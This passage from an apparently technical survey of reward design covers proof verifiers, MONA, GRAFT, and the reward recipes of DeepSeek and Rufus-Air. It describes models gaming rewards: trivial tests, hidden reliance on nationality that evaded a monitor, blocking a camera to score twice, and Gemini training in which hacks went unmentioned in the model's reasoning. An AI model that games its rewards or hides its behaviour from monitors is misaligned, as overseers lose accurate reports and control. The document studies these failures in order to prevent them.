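Later work confirms that the loophole DeepSeek closed is common. Kong and colleagues had language models check 888 proofs that experts had analysed, then graded both the models' verdicts and their reasons. GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting rejected 73.3% of the flawed proofs, but for sound reasons in only 55.1%. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 96.4% of the valid proofs and rejected only 37.9% of the flawed ones.

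Kong and colleagues trained their own verifier and found that rewarding good reasons as well as correct verdicts raised the share of flawed proofs it rejected from 67.3% to 72.1%. DeepSeek had found no such improvement in scoring accuracy. The test set had 94 proofs, so the difference is five proofs at most and is only weak evidence that better reasons lead to better verdicts.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) rewarded only the verdict in *ProofVerifier* and had a different problem. Even a random guess is right about half the time, so training sometimes rewarded repetitive or garbled analyses that happened to end with the correct verdict. Such analyses became more common, and the model often broke down within 5 to 10 training steps of the first visible signs. They added a second model that checks for loops, irrelevant insertions and unsupported verdicts, and cancels the reward when it finds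 any. In one stretch of training, it flagged between 0.6% and 2.0% of responses. It doesn't check the mathematics, though, so a fluent analysis built on an invented error would still receive the full reward.

The length of the analyses also caused problems, because accepting a proof takes fewer words than explaining an error. GRPO gives more weight to each token in a short answer, and Yang and colleagues found that this pushed the verifier towards short, superficial acceptances. Weighting all tokens equally led to rambling, so they used a mixture of the two weightings. If one analysis has 100 tokens and another has 900, the mixture gives the short one 34% of the total weight, compared with 50% under GRPO's standard weighting and 10% under equal weighting.

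To label proofs, Yang and colleagues collected five judgements of each proof from three language models and kept only the proofs on which all five agreed. People then checked samples from each source, and the researchers threw out 12 of the 30 sources. In the sources that passed, the labels matched human judgement 94.3% of the time on average. The final training set had 20,904 examples. The human checking took under 100 hours, compared with an estimated 1,200 or more for labelling everything by hand.

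The trained 32-billion-parameter verifier judged 82.4% of 238 human-labelled proofs correctly, up from 72.5% before training. The 8-billion-parameter version reached 76.8% but rejected only about 57% of the flawed proofs, so using it as the training reward would often reinforce bad arguments.

### Errors shared by prover and checker

DeepSeek's generator and verifier are closely related because, in each round, Shao and colleagues started the generator from the weights of the newly trained verifier. In the high-compute search, one model did both jobs. If both models accept the same invalid argument, the generator receives a full reward for using it. The automatic labels then mark the proof as correct, and the next verifier learns to accept the argument with more confidence.

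Checkers seem to be more lenient with models related to them. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) had 37 models check their own and each other's solutions to nine sets of problems. The more a checker's own solutions resembled the solver's, the more often it accepted wrong answers. Models gained least from checking their own work and most from being checked by a model from another family.

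In an invented example, a solver is right 60% of the time, and its checker accepts 90% of right answers. If the checker also accepts 30% of wrong answers, 82% of the accepted answers are right. If it accepts 60% of wrong answers, only 69% are. Lu and colleagues studied ordinary models on tasks with checkable answers, so trained proof verifiers might behave differently.

*QED* (An, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports the same tendency in research-level proofs. In early versions of the system, one model wrote and checked the proofs in separate calls, and it often missed subtle flaws in its own work. Models also sometimes got a proof accepted by changing the problem, for example by adding an assumption or proving only a special case.

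The later version of QED compares the problem statement word for word, checks citations separately and only then examines the argument in detail. In a test with GPT-5.5 as both prover and checker, it accepted 17 of 214 proofs, and experts agreed with all 17. Carefully separating the checks can therefore work even with a single model. But with only 17 accepted proofs, the true error rate among them could still be as high as about 16%.

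Expert grading is the best evidence against widespread shared errors in DeepSeekMath-V2. The proofs that experts accepted in full had passed all 64 automatic checks, and on the unsolved problems the generator usually identified the real faults in its own attempts. This evidence comes from 24 contest problems, so it doesn't show that the verifier would be as reliable on research mathematics.

Formal proofs offer stronger protection because their checkers are ordinary programs that share no training with the prover. Even so, Breitner explains in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that Lean users run several independently written checkers, in the hope that a bug in one is absent from the others. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, also reports using two tools to confirm that the theorem proved was exactly the standard statement. This check rules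 out the altered problems that An and colleagues encountered.

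## Approval and penalties applied to a model's steps

A gap in a proof is an error even if nobody notices it, so a proof checker's score is either right or wrong. Most of an agent's actions have no such standard, so someone has to judge whether sending an email or deleting a file was a good move, either by its results or by how sensible it looked at the time.

### The case for supervising process

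In *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022), Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun of Ought argue for judging steps by how sensible they look in advance. One of their examples is a system that advises a business. Developers could train it on financial returns, so that it learns to make decisions that look good in hindsight, or train it to imitate decisions that a supervisor with good analytical tools endorses beforehand.

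Training on returns carries the risk described by Goodhart's law. Nobody can precisely specify a goal such as "cause no side effects we would dislike if we understood them", so developers reward something measurable. A capable enough system may then find it easier to tamper with the measurement than to do the work. Under process supervision, the system gets no reward for making a profit in a way the supervisor would not endorse, even if nobody thought to forbid it. Ought calls this "safety by construction".

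Supervising process is also useful when outcomes arrive too late to train on. People can check the reasoning behind a 30-year forecast or a new policy before its results are known. Similarly, engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying it.

The argument holds only if the work can be divided into steps small enough for people to judge well. It also concerns systems made of separately trained parts whose roles people understand. Scoring the steps written by one large network offers much less protection, because training still adjusts the whole network to raise the total score. Many step-reward methods for mathematics also kept a reward for the final answer, so a model could still be rewarded for reaching that answer by an unforeseen route.

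Ought expects strong pressure to move away from process-based systems, since training a whole system on a single metric will almost always raise that metric. Computer vision and language processing both moved from structured systems to end-to-end training, and one commenter asked why anyone with a process-based system would resist doing the same. The spread of verifiable rewards since 2022 suggests this pressure is real.

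### MONA: no reward from later steps

In *MONA* (myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) apply a version of this argument to reinforcement learning. They target multi-step reward hacking, in which a policy earns a high reward through an undesired plan that needs at least two coordinated steps.

Ordinary reinforcement learning can find such plans because it credits each step with the rewards that follow. At step $i$ it maximises the expected value of

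$$r_i+\sum_{j>i}\gamma^{\,j-i}\,r_j$$

where γ discounts later rewards. MONA replaces the sum with an overseer's forecast:

$$r^I_i+r^A_i$$

Here $r^I_i$ is the immediate reward and $r^A_i$, the approval, is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. If each step is treated as a single action, this amounts to setting γ to zero in PPO's advantage formula, so the advantage is the step's own reward minus the value function's prediction of it.

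In a hypothetical example, a policy writes tests for a program and then writes the program. An overseer rewards the policy for writing correct tests, and the reward for the program is the share of tests it passes.

| Tests | Reward for the tests | Reward for the program | Credit to the tests, ordinary RL (γ = 1) | Credit to the tests, MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Thorough | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.9 |

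If the policy writes easy tests half the time and thorough tests half the time, PPO's expected total is 1.7. Easy tests then get an advantage of +0.2 and thorough ones −0.2, so training favours easy tests. Under MONA both advantages are zero, so training favours neither kind. An overseer who also valued coverage could add 0.3 for thorough tests, and MONA would then favour them.

The Delta rule that Gao, Xu and colleagues used in mathematics also gave nearly every step a return equal to its own score, except that every step's return still included the reward for a correct final answer. MONA excludes that reward from the returns of earlier steps as well.

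### Results in three test environments

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three small environments, giving both methods the same rewards. The first two used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, and had two steps per episode.

The first was a full version of the example above. The model wrote tests for a programming task, and a language model scored them for validity and correctness but not for coverage. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct tests that were trivial to pass, such as tests that all had the same expected output. Its measured reward was higher than MONA's, but its programs did worse on good-quality held-out tests. The overoptimisation experiments showed the same pattern, except that here the policy had made its own proxy easier to satisfy. Farquhar and colleagues had told the model to act as a bad programmer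 to leave room for improvement, and this may have affected how it learned.

In the second environment, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the application from the summary alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the rewarded decision, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time.

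Both methods kept the monitor's penalties below 0.002 on a scale of 0 to 1, but the ordinary policy scored higher than should have been possible without using nationality. Changing only the nationality in each application sharply reduced that policy's performance, which showed that its decisions depended on nationality. The MONA policy scored about as high as possible without that information, and changing the nationality made no difference.

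A mistake in one experiment suggests that the monitor did not cause the hidden use of nationality. Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed the monitor's sign, so it rewarded mentions of nationality. The ordinary policy still used nationality without mentioning it. The researchers think the model was reluctant to mention nationality even before training. The reward for the final decision was therefore enough to produce the hidden use.

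The third environment was a grid on which an agent pushes blocks into a hole. Each block adds 1 point and each move subtracts 0.01. A camera ends the episode when it detects a block going in, so an agent can score twice by first using a block to obstruct the camera's view. If the intended solution takes 5 moves, it scores 0.95, and if the trick takes 15, it scores 1.85. Agents that optimised over a long horizon learned the trick, but MONA's one-step agent did not.

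The approval in that test came from a well-behaved policy's value function, which is an unusually good source. With added noise, the agent needed to look further ahead to solve the task. Even with a lot of noise, the agent performed well at some horizon without using the trick.

### Approval as a forecast

MONA depends on the overseer judging an action without seeing its results. To test this, Farquhar and colleagues let a frozen copy of the decision-maker finish each loan application and used the reward that copy earned as the approval. The policy being trained could no longer coordinate with its future self, but it learned to influence the frozen copy, and nationality affected the decisions again.

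The same requirement rules out some automated ways to score steps. Monte Carlo labels, like those in *Math-Shepherd*, depend on how the attempt turns out. If the final reward can be gamed, these labels would give higher scores to earlier steps that make gaming it more likely.

Farquhar and colleagues describe several ways for overseers to evaluate an agent's actions. The safest is to ask whether an action would help the overseers finish the task themselves, but this limits the agent to plans that people could carry out. Farquhar and colleagues think overseers should often predict how useful an action will be if the agent continues, because judging a plan is easier than executing it. An overseer could also consult a prediction market. In the loan task, though, traders might notice the hidden information and forecast a high reward without saying why.

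### What MONA costs

A policy trained with MONA learns only plans whose value the overseer can foresee, so it misses some good plans as well as bad ones. The standard example of a good plan that is hard to foresee is move 37 in the second game between AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, and the champion Lee Sedol. Top players first thought the move was a blunder, and an overseer would probably have given it a low score. Giving up such moves would be pointless in Go, because the rules define winning exactly. Giving up good plans is easier to justify where a surprisingly high reward could mean either a brilliant plan or a faulty measurement.

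The experiments hardly measure how much reward MONA loses when the overseer can't recognise a good strategy, because none of the three environments contained such a strategy. MONA lowered the measured reward in the programming and loan tasks, but much of the lost reward came from hacks. Getting an informed forecast for every step of a long task would also be expensive.

MONA does not protect against a hack that fits into one step. In the programming task, the model could still write a program that recognises the expected tests and returns the listed answers. MONA would also not prevent the flattery in OpenAI's GPT-4o update, since a single flattering answer gets a thumbs-up without any further steps. A policy can also gain reward by making a single action look more useful than it is, because approval remains part of the reward.

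Developers therefore have to choose steps short enough to evaluate and too short for any single one to do serious damage. They can also let reward flow back over a few steps instead of none, which tends to improve performance but makes some hacks possible. In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of that time, because people could still detect and patch those systems' hacks. They proposed it for later systems whose plans people might not understand.

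### A penalty that reached the written reasoning

Reasoning models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to see how a model reached its result. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to this reasoning. Over the run, hacking-related terms became 61% less frequent, while the share of reward hacks that went unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

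These percentages measure different things. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, quotes the relevant passage of Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which also contains a third figure.

| Change during training | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Down 61% | Frequency of hacking-related terms, relative to the start |
| From 11.2% to 36.4% | Share of all reward hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them |
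| Up 26% | Solution features associated with reward hacking, relative to the start |

The 36.4% is a share of the hacks, not of all the model's tasks. The passage gives no overall rate of hacking.

As a rough calculation, suppose there were 100 hacks at the start and the number grew by 26%, like the associated features. Silent hacks would then rise from 11 to about 46, and openly discussed ones would fall from 89 to about 80. That 10% drop is much smaller than the 61% fall in hacking-related terms. Someone who searched the reasoning for suspicious words would have seen a large improvement while the hacking probably got worse.

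In a comparable run after Google had hidden the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the pressure on the reasoning caused the drop in mentions. The comparison doesn't show whether the same pressure caused the 26% rise, since training on a flawed reward can increase hacking even without a penalty. The affected run was small and not part of any production model, so the effect may differ in size in a large run.

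Google cites the episode as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. OpenAI researchers had reported in 2025 that training against a monitor of a model's reasoning can help at first, but with stronger optimisation the model can keep misbehaving and stop revealing it in its reasoning.

### Correct steps, acceptable actions and harmless wording

"Process-based feedback" can refer to any of the targets in this table.

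| Target of the feedback | What the judge asks | How a policy can score well without improving |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness of a step | Does this line follow from the earlier ones? | Write many trivial lines that are correct |
| Acceptability of an action | Does this look like a good move, given what is known now? | Make a bad move look useful |
| Wording of reasoning | Does the text mention anything forbidden? | Do the forbidden thing without mentioning it |

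A mathematical solution consists of its steps. A false step is false however the policy phrases it, and an expert or a program like Lean can often establish that it is false. The good results from PRMs in mathematics depend on steps being checkable in this way, so they don't show that an overseer can forecast the value of an agent's action, which depends on future events.

Written reasoning is a different case because developers want it mainly as evidence of what the model is doing. A penalty on the wording rewards the policy for changing that evidence, which is usually easier than dropping a shortcut that earns high reward. In the loan task, the monitor gave nearly identical scores to a policy that used nationality and one that didn't.

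Google's accident is a warning about penalising what a model reveals. It is no reason to expect that grading the lines of a proof will make a policy hide its errors, since a proof with a hidden gap is still invalid. MONA's results concern rewards that flow between steps, so they provide little evidence about whether a penalty within one step will be safe. Developers who add a reward model also have to decide which part of an answer to give it. The next section describes this choice for DeepSeek-R1.

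### GRAFT: confining what the model learns from a hack

A monitor that detects some hacks can be used to lower the reward whenever it finds one, but the policy can then earn more by switching to hacks that the monitor misses. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) leaves the reward unchanged and uses the monitor to decide which of the model's parameters are updated on an answer.

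Their method, GRAFT, freezes the original model and adds two sets of new neurons to every layer, called the retain adapter and the forget adapter. Training then works as follows:

1. The policy writes answers with both adapters switched on, and the monitor flags some of them as hacks.
2. Answers without a flag update both adapters. Flagged answers update only the forget adapter, at double strength.
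3. The model also trains on separate "anchor" tasks with only the retain adapter switched on, so that it learns to work without the other one.
4. After training, developers remove the forget adapter.

GRAFT also changes the baseline in GRPO's advantage. Suppose a group has a flagged hack with reward 1, an honest right answer with reward 1 and two wrong answers with reward 0. Ordinary GRPO subtracts the mean of 0.5 and divides by the standard deviation, also 0.5, which gives advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1. If the retain adapter skipped the hack, its remaining advantages would add up to −1. GRAFT leaves the hack out of the mean, which becomes 0.33, and still divides by 0.5. The honest answer gets +1.33 and each wrong one gets −0.67, so the advantages that reach the retain adapter add up to zero.

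Ward and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-8B with an arithmetic puzzle. The model had to return a solution and a test to check it, and it earned the reward if the solution passed. It could cheat by writing a test that always passes, by deleting the rule that each number may be used only once, or by swapping in an easier problem. The monitor detected only the tests that always pass.

| Training | Hacking after training |
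|---|---|
| No intervention | Tests that always pass, in most answers |
| Penalty for detected hacks | No such tests, but a deleted rule in about 26% of answers |
| Both adapters, no use of the monitor, one removed afterwards | About 22% of answers |
| GRAFT, before removing the forget adapter | Up to 38% of answers |
| GRAFT, after removing it | Almost none |

The penalised model would have looked free of hacks by the monitor's count. In a version of the puzzles where cheating was impossible, the GRAFT model's solve rate was also about 16 percentage points higher than the starting model's, roughly matching the best of the other methods.

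It is less obvious why GRAFT removes hacks that the monitor never flags, since those update both adapters. One explanation is that a policy already earning full reward from detectable hacks gains little from discovering others. This fits the puzzle, where other kinds of hack did not emerge, but not some smaller experiments in which the policy used undetectable hacks throughout training. Ward and colleagues suggest that the forget adapter may learn features common to both kinds of hack and so account for most of the learning, but they call their evidence for this weak.

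The smaller experiments used a 135-million-parameter model on six toy tasks. In one, the model answered simple questions and earned a bonus for words such as "actually" and "indeed". The monitor caught all of these words except "indeed", and training with a penalty led the model to say "indeed" constantly. GRAFT reduced hacking more than any other method across the six tasks, although its anchor training in these experiments included some penalties. Without anchor training, performance on the intended task fell to nearly zero in two tasks.

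Ward and colleagues also used GRAFT to fine-tune a 32-billion-parameter model on recorded coding sessions, half of which contained hacks, with a fifth of the hacks labelled. When prompted to cheat on 99 new tasks, the GRAFT model never did, while a model trained only on clean sessions cheated on about 30% of them. Without the prompt to cheat, GRAFT had no clear advantage over most other methods. The experiment used supervised learning with a single run per method, and a model that refuses to cheat when told to is also failing to follow instructions.

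Removing GRAFT's forget adapter can also remove useful skills that the adapter learned from unflagged answers, and the intended task often suffers more than it does under a penalty. If the policy comes to produce only hacks, there are no honest answers left to reinforce. GRAFT can also fail to remove hacks that differ too much from the ones the monitor detects.

In *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) stress that they used only small models and simple monitors. The monitors in the reinforcement learning experiments followed fixed rules with a known blind spot, whereas a developer would more likely use a language model, whose errors are harder to describe. The researchers also chose tasks in which penalties were known to backfire, so the results don't show how often this happens in practice.

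## Learned rewards in DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V4 and Rufus-Air

A reasoning model's response consists of written reasoning and a final answer, and a reward model can evaluate either or both. To train R1, a reasoning model released in January 2025, DeepSeek used one reward model that evaluated only the final answer and another that evaluated the whole response.

DeepSeek-R1, the later DeepSeek-V4 and Amazon's Rufus-Air all combine verifiable rewards with learned ones. Their published recipes show how developers use learned rewards when they are also trying to build a competitive model.

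### What carries over from PPO

All three recipes use GRPO, which keeps PPO's probability ratio and clipping, but at some settings clipping limits updates only weakly. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports a clipping parameter ε of 10 for the first round of reinforcement learning, compared with a typical 0.2. Updates on a batch therefore keep reinforcing a good answer's tokens until their probability reaches 11 times its old value, instead of 1.2 times. The lower limit becomes 1 − 10 = −9, and a ratio of probabilities can't be negative, so clipping doesn't limit how far the probability of a bad answer falls. DeepSeek found that lower values of ε cut off the gradient for many tokens and hurt performance, while higher values could make training unstable.

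The KL penalty was also weak, with a coefficient of 0.001, and DeepSeek replaced the reference policy with the latest policy every 400 steps. The penalty therefore discouraged large changes within each 400-step period but did little to limit how far the policy moved over the whole of training.

Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe seven stages of reinforcement learning in *Rufus-Air*. Five use GRPO, and two use GSPO, a relative of GRPO that calculates one probability ratio for the whole answer. The researchers turned the KL penalty off for reasoning but kept a small one for web search. The search policy's entropy, a measure of how random its choices are, rose from 0.72 to 1.12 without the penalty, but only to 0.94 with it.

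### DeepSeek-R1: preference rewards for 400 steps

DeepSeek first trained R1-Zero entirely on rule-based rewards, without prior supervised fine-tuning. A program assigned one reward by checking final answers and running tests on code, and a second reward of equal weight encouraged the required format. Accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. But R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning and was weak at writing and general questions.

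For R1, DeepSeek alternated between the two kinds of training. It fine-tuned the model on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning, ran reinforcement learning, fine-tuned again on selected answers and other data, and then ran a second round of reinforcement learning. The second round used these rewards:

| Prompts | Reward | What it judges |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, coding and logic | Rules | Correctness and format |
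| General prompts in the helpfulness set | Helpfulness reward model, plus format | Final summary |
| General prompts in the safety set | Safety reward model, plus format | Reasoning and final summary |
| All prompts | Share of words in the target language | Reasoning |

Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, labelled the training data for the helpfulness model. It judged each pair of answers four times with their positions assigned at random, because language models can favour whichever answer comes first. DeepSeek averaged the four judgements and kept only pairs with a clear difference. It also kept the lengths of preferred and rejected answers similar across the dataset, so that the reward model would not learn to judge answers by their length. This produced 66,000 pairs. DeepSeek trained the safety model on 106,000 prompts with answers labelled safe or unsafe.

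DeepSeek applied the helpfulness reward model only to the final summary so that it would interfere as little as possible with the reasoning. The policy therefore can't raise its score by making the reasoning sound helpful. But under GRPO, a high score for the summary still reinforces the reasoning that came before it.

The safety model reads the reasoning as well as the answer because both can contain harmful content. If users can see the reasoning, dangerous instructions are as harmful there as in the answer. But penalising the reasoning can also train the policy to leave out signs of harmful intent, as in the Google training run described in the previous section. Developers who want to monitor the reasoning have to weigh this risk against the harm the text itself could do.

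Each general prompt belonged to either the helpfulness set or the safety set, so DeepSeek didn't have to weigh a helpfulness score against a safety score on any one prompt. The balance between helpfulness and safety depended on how many prompts of each kind it used. As with the tagged prompts in Llama 2's training, a bare refusal to a safety prompt could score as well as a safe and useful answer.

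DeepSeek used no learned rewards for reasoning tasks because it had seen policies exploit them in large-scale training. For general tasks, it had no rule to check the answers, so it used learned preference rewards but limited the training on them. It added these rewards and the general prompts only in the last 400 of the second round's 1,700 steps. DeepSeek reports that longer training on the preference rewards may lead to reward hacking. In its example, the reward from the helpfulness model kept rising while performance on Codeforces, a set of programming competition problems, fell.

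This resembles the overoptimisation curves of Gao and colleagues, except that the measure that fell was programming skill, not the quality of the answers the reward model was scoring. The example therefore shows that a preference reward can damage other abilities, but it is weaker evidence that the general answers also got worse.

DeepSeek also tried process reward models (PRMs) and gave three reasons for abandoning them. First, a single step is hard to define in general reasoning. Second, it is hard to tell whether a step is correct, since automatic labels were unsatisfactory and human labels don't scale. Third, a learned PRM is prone to reward hacking, and retraining it takes extra computation and complicates the pipeline. DeepSeek still considered PRMs useful for ranking finished answers and guiding a search. Fixes such as PURE's minimum rule address the third problem but don't make steps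 easier to define or judge.

### DeepSeek-V4: one network as policy and judge

For V4, DeepSeek trained separate specialist models in fields such as mathematics, coding, agent tasks and instruction following. Each model went through supervised fine-tuning and then GRPO, with rewards suited to its field (*DeepSeek-V4*, 2026). For tasks that a program can't easily check, DeepSeek replaced the scalar reward model with a generative one guided by rubrics.

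The same network acts as both policy and judge. It writes several answers to a prompt, then reads each one together with the rubric, reasons about how well it meets the criteria and gives it a score. GRPO turns the scores into advantages. DeepSeek also applies reinforcement learning to the judging, so training improves the network at both writing and judging answers.

DeepSeek says this needs few human annotations and makes the scoring highly robust because the judge can use everything the policy has learned about reasoning. The argument is plausible, since a judge that reasons can check a calculation or notice a missing condition, while a scalar reward model outputs a number without any reasoning steps.

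But the benchmark results are poor evidence for the claim about scoring. V4 also had a new architecture, a new optimiser and more than 32 trillion tokens of pretraining data, any of which could explain its performance. A direct test would be to compare the judge's scores with human ratings throughout training, or to train the same policy against a scalar reward model.

Using one network for both jobs also risks the shared errors described for DeepSeekMath-V2, and a rubric helps only if one of its criteria exposes the error.

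DeepSeek then combined the specialists through on-policy distillation. A single student model generates its own answers and learns to match the probabilities of the specialists, which act as teachers, by minimising the reverse KL divergence from student to teacher. If the student gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.05, that token contributes 0.5 × log(10), or about 1.15 nats, to the divergence. The student therefore learns to avoid tokens to which the teacher gives a low probability.

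Giving each specialist its own rewards is another way to handle multiple objectives. The mathematics specialist, for example, never has to trade correct answers for a better writing style. Conflicts can still arise when one student has to imitate all the specialists. The student doesn't optimise the judge's score in this stage, but if a specialist has learned to exploit its judge, the student can copy that behaviour.

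### What published experiments show about rubric rewards

Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, tested rubric rewards more directly. They write the rubric for each prompt before training starts, so every answer to that prompt faces the same criteria. They also write small programs to check requirements such as a word limit. A language model marks each rubric item yes, partly or no, worth 1, 0.5 or 0, and separately rates the whole answer from 0 to 10. The reward is

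$$R=\frac{s_r+s_c+\alpha s_g}{2+\alpha}$$

where $s_r$ is the weighted average of the rubric marks, $s_c$ the share of programmed checks passed, $s_g$ the overall rating divided by 10 and α a weight. If a prompt has no programmed checks, $s_c$ drops out and the denominator becomes $1+\alpha$.

If three rubric items have weights of 3, 2 and 1, and an answer is graded yes, partly and no on them, its rubric score is (3 + 1 + 0)/6 = 0.67. If the answer also passes three of four checks and gets an overall rating of 8, its reward at α = 1 is 0.74. Weng and colleagues lower α during training, so the overall rating, the least specific part of the reward, counts for less over time.

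A 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model scored 80.0% on RewardBench 2 as a plain judge and 85.1% with this method. The gain was largest on precise instructions, where accuracy rose from 61.8% to 71.0%. Weng and colleagues then used the reward to train four policies, whose average scores on five benchmarks rose by 4.7 to 8.7 points. These gains are relative to the policies before reinforcement learning, so they don't show how much a rubric adds to an ordinary reward model.

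Averaging rubric marks can also hide differences. If one answer scores 0.9 for accuracy and 0.3 for clarity, and another scores 0.6 for both, their averages are equal and GRPO can't prefer either. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MatrixReward*, try to keep more of this information. For each rubric item, a judge compares every pair of answers in the group, which gives each answer a win rate on each item. Items count for more if they separate the answers well and don't duplicate other items. The reward is then

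$$r=\frac{D^-}{D^++D^-}$$

where $D^+$ is the answer's distance from an ideal profile made of the best result on each item, and $D^-$ is its distance from the worst.

The method doesn't break every tie. Suppose three answers have win rates of (1, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 1) on two equally important items. Each is as far from the best profile as from the worst, so all three get a reward of 0.5.

Shen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with several kinds of reward and averaged the results over four benchmarks of open-ended answers. MatrixReward scored 63.0, compared with 54.8 for GRPO with a separate score for each answer. Using separate scores in MatrixReward lowered its result to 57.9, so much of the gain came from comparing answers in pairs. With eight answers and four rubric items, comparing pairs takes 112 judgements per prompt instead of 32. Comparing each pair on all four items at once takes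 only 28 requests per prompt and scored 62.2.

The model that supplied the rewards was also the judge on the benchmarks. Every method compared had this advantage, but a method that was better at exploiting the judge would have scored higher. A different judge, or human readers, would give stronger evidence.

### Rufus-Air: the reward model comes last

Amazon built Rufus-Air from an open base model with 106 billion parameters, GLM-4.5-Air-Base. It began with supervised fine-tuning on about 9 million examples and then ran seven stages of reinforcement learning in this order:

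| Stage | Source of the reward | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Programs that check the answer | GSPO |
| Coding | Tests, all of which must pass | GSPO |
| Instruction following | Rubric, with every item required | GRPO |
| General agent | Program that checks the final state of a simulated system | GRPO |
| Coding agent | Tests run after the task | GRPO |
| Search agent | Language model that compares the answer with a known one | GRPO without standard deviation |
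| RLHF | Open reward model with a length penalty | GRPO |

Chang and colleagues ordered the stages mainly by how easily a policy could exploit the rewards. Instruction following comes early, even though its rubrics rely partly on a language model judge, because the policy could already do much of what the rubrics required and had little room to exploit the judge. The RLHF stage comes last because its reward model scores open-ended quality, where exploitation is a real risk.

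Putting RLHF last means that no later stage can build on bad habits the model learns from it, but also that none can correct them. Amazon gives a different reason for this order, which is that it shortens the time the model trains on an exploitable reward. That reason is weaker because the stages are separate, so each reward is used only during its own stage, whatever the order. Amazon also kept the RLHF stage short and released the checkpoint from iteration 29.

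Chang and colleagues acknowledge that the order doesn't protect earlier gains, because each stage changes the same parameters. The losses across the RLHF stage were small. Scores fell from 37.2% to 37.1% on BrowseComp, the main search benchmark, and from 54.0% to 51.4% on Seal-0, a smaller one. The results show that this order works, but Chang and colleagues didn't train the full series in a different order, so another might work better.

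#### Choosing prompts for the reward model

The reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, was already public. Chang and colleagues needed only prompts, since the policy would write the answers and the reward model would score them. Three choices failed:

1. The unfiltered prompts from HH-RLHF, a public dataset about helpful and harmless answers, noticeably damaged coding and instruction following.
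2. HelpSteer3 had more varied and complex prompts, which the reward model struggled to score consistently. The reward rose slowly while scientific reasoning and instruction following got worse.
3. Prompts about agent tasks and detailed instructions didn't work because the reward model couldn't tell reliably whether an answer met complex requirements.

They settled on 75,815 HH-RLHF prompts, after removing those whose example answers were empty or otherwise faulty. A check on existing answers would have favoured HelpSteer3, because the reward model scored HelpSteer3's preferred answers 6.7 points above the rejected ones on average, compared with 4.2 points for HH-RLHF. As in the benchmark studies discussed earlier, separating fixed pairs well did not guarantee useful rewards for a policy's own answers.

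The length penalty lowers the score of an overlong answer if the score is positive and leaves negative scores unchanged, probably because shrinking a negative score would raise it (half of −4 is −2). But the zero point of a Bradley–Terry reward model is arbitrary, so adding ten points to every score would make the penalty apply to many more answers.

The policy's scores on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult open-ended prompts, rose after this stage. Claude Sonnet 4, a language model from another family, compared the policy's answers with those of an early GPT-4. The policy's win rate rose from 83.06% to 89.05% on hard prompts and from 38.56% to 52.97% on creative writing. Because the judge was separate from Skywork, it is less likely that the policy merely exploited Skywork's errors, although Claude and Skywork could share some preferences.

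Even after this gain, Rufus-Air scored below the original developer's version of GLM-4.5-Air, which achieved 60.3% in creative writing. The RLHF stage was also meant to make answers less harmful, but none of the evaluation benchmarks measures harmfulness.

### Optional criteria and noisy scores

In Rufus-Air's instruction-following stage, an answer earns the reward only if it meets every item in the rubric. Chang and colleagues limited the rubrics to requirements, such as avoiding shellfish for a user with an allergy. When they added desirable but optional items, bringing the total to about ten per prompt, the policy began writing long, redundant answers aimed at covering everything.

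Suppose a user asks for a quick dinner without shellfish, and the rubric also includes wine pairings, nutrition facts and storage advice. A short recipe that meets the request fails those three items and gets no reward, while a long answer that covers everything gets the full reward. If the rubric contains only the user's requirements, the extra material adds no reward and may violate a requirement, such as a word limit. With requirement-only rubrics, the average response shrank from about 5,400 tokens to 3,600, and accuracy on IFBench, a test of following precise instructions, rose from 63.8% to 77.8%.

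A weighted average of rubric items, like the one Weng and colleagues use, may have the same weakness. Mentioning each optional item adds some reward, so the policy has an incentive to pad its responses unless another part of the reward discourages it.

The second finding comes from the search stage, where a language model scored each final answer from 0 to 1 and sometimes gave the same answer different scores. Standard GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which removes the size of the differences. If $k$ of $G$ answers share a higher score and the rest share a lower one, the advantage of a better answer is

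$$\sqrt{\frac{(G-k)(G-1)}{kG}}$$

however large the gap between the two scores. With 16 answers and one better than the rest, this is 3.75. The table shows what happens when the gap is real and when it could easily be a grading error.

| Scores in a group of 16 | Advantage with division | Advantage without division |
|---|---|---|
| One answer at 1.0, the rest at 0 | +3.75 | +0.94 |
| One answer at 0.1, the rest at 0 | +3.75 | +0.09 |

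Dividing by the group's standard deviation gives a doubtful reward of a tenth of a point as much influence as the full point for a solved question, while subtracting only the mean keeps the tenfold difference. The problem was common because Chang and colleagues had selected questions that the policy initially solved one to three times in eight attempts, which produced many groups with a single high score.

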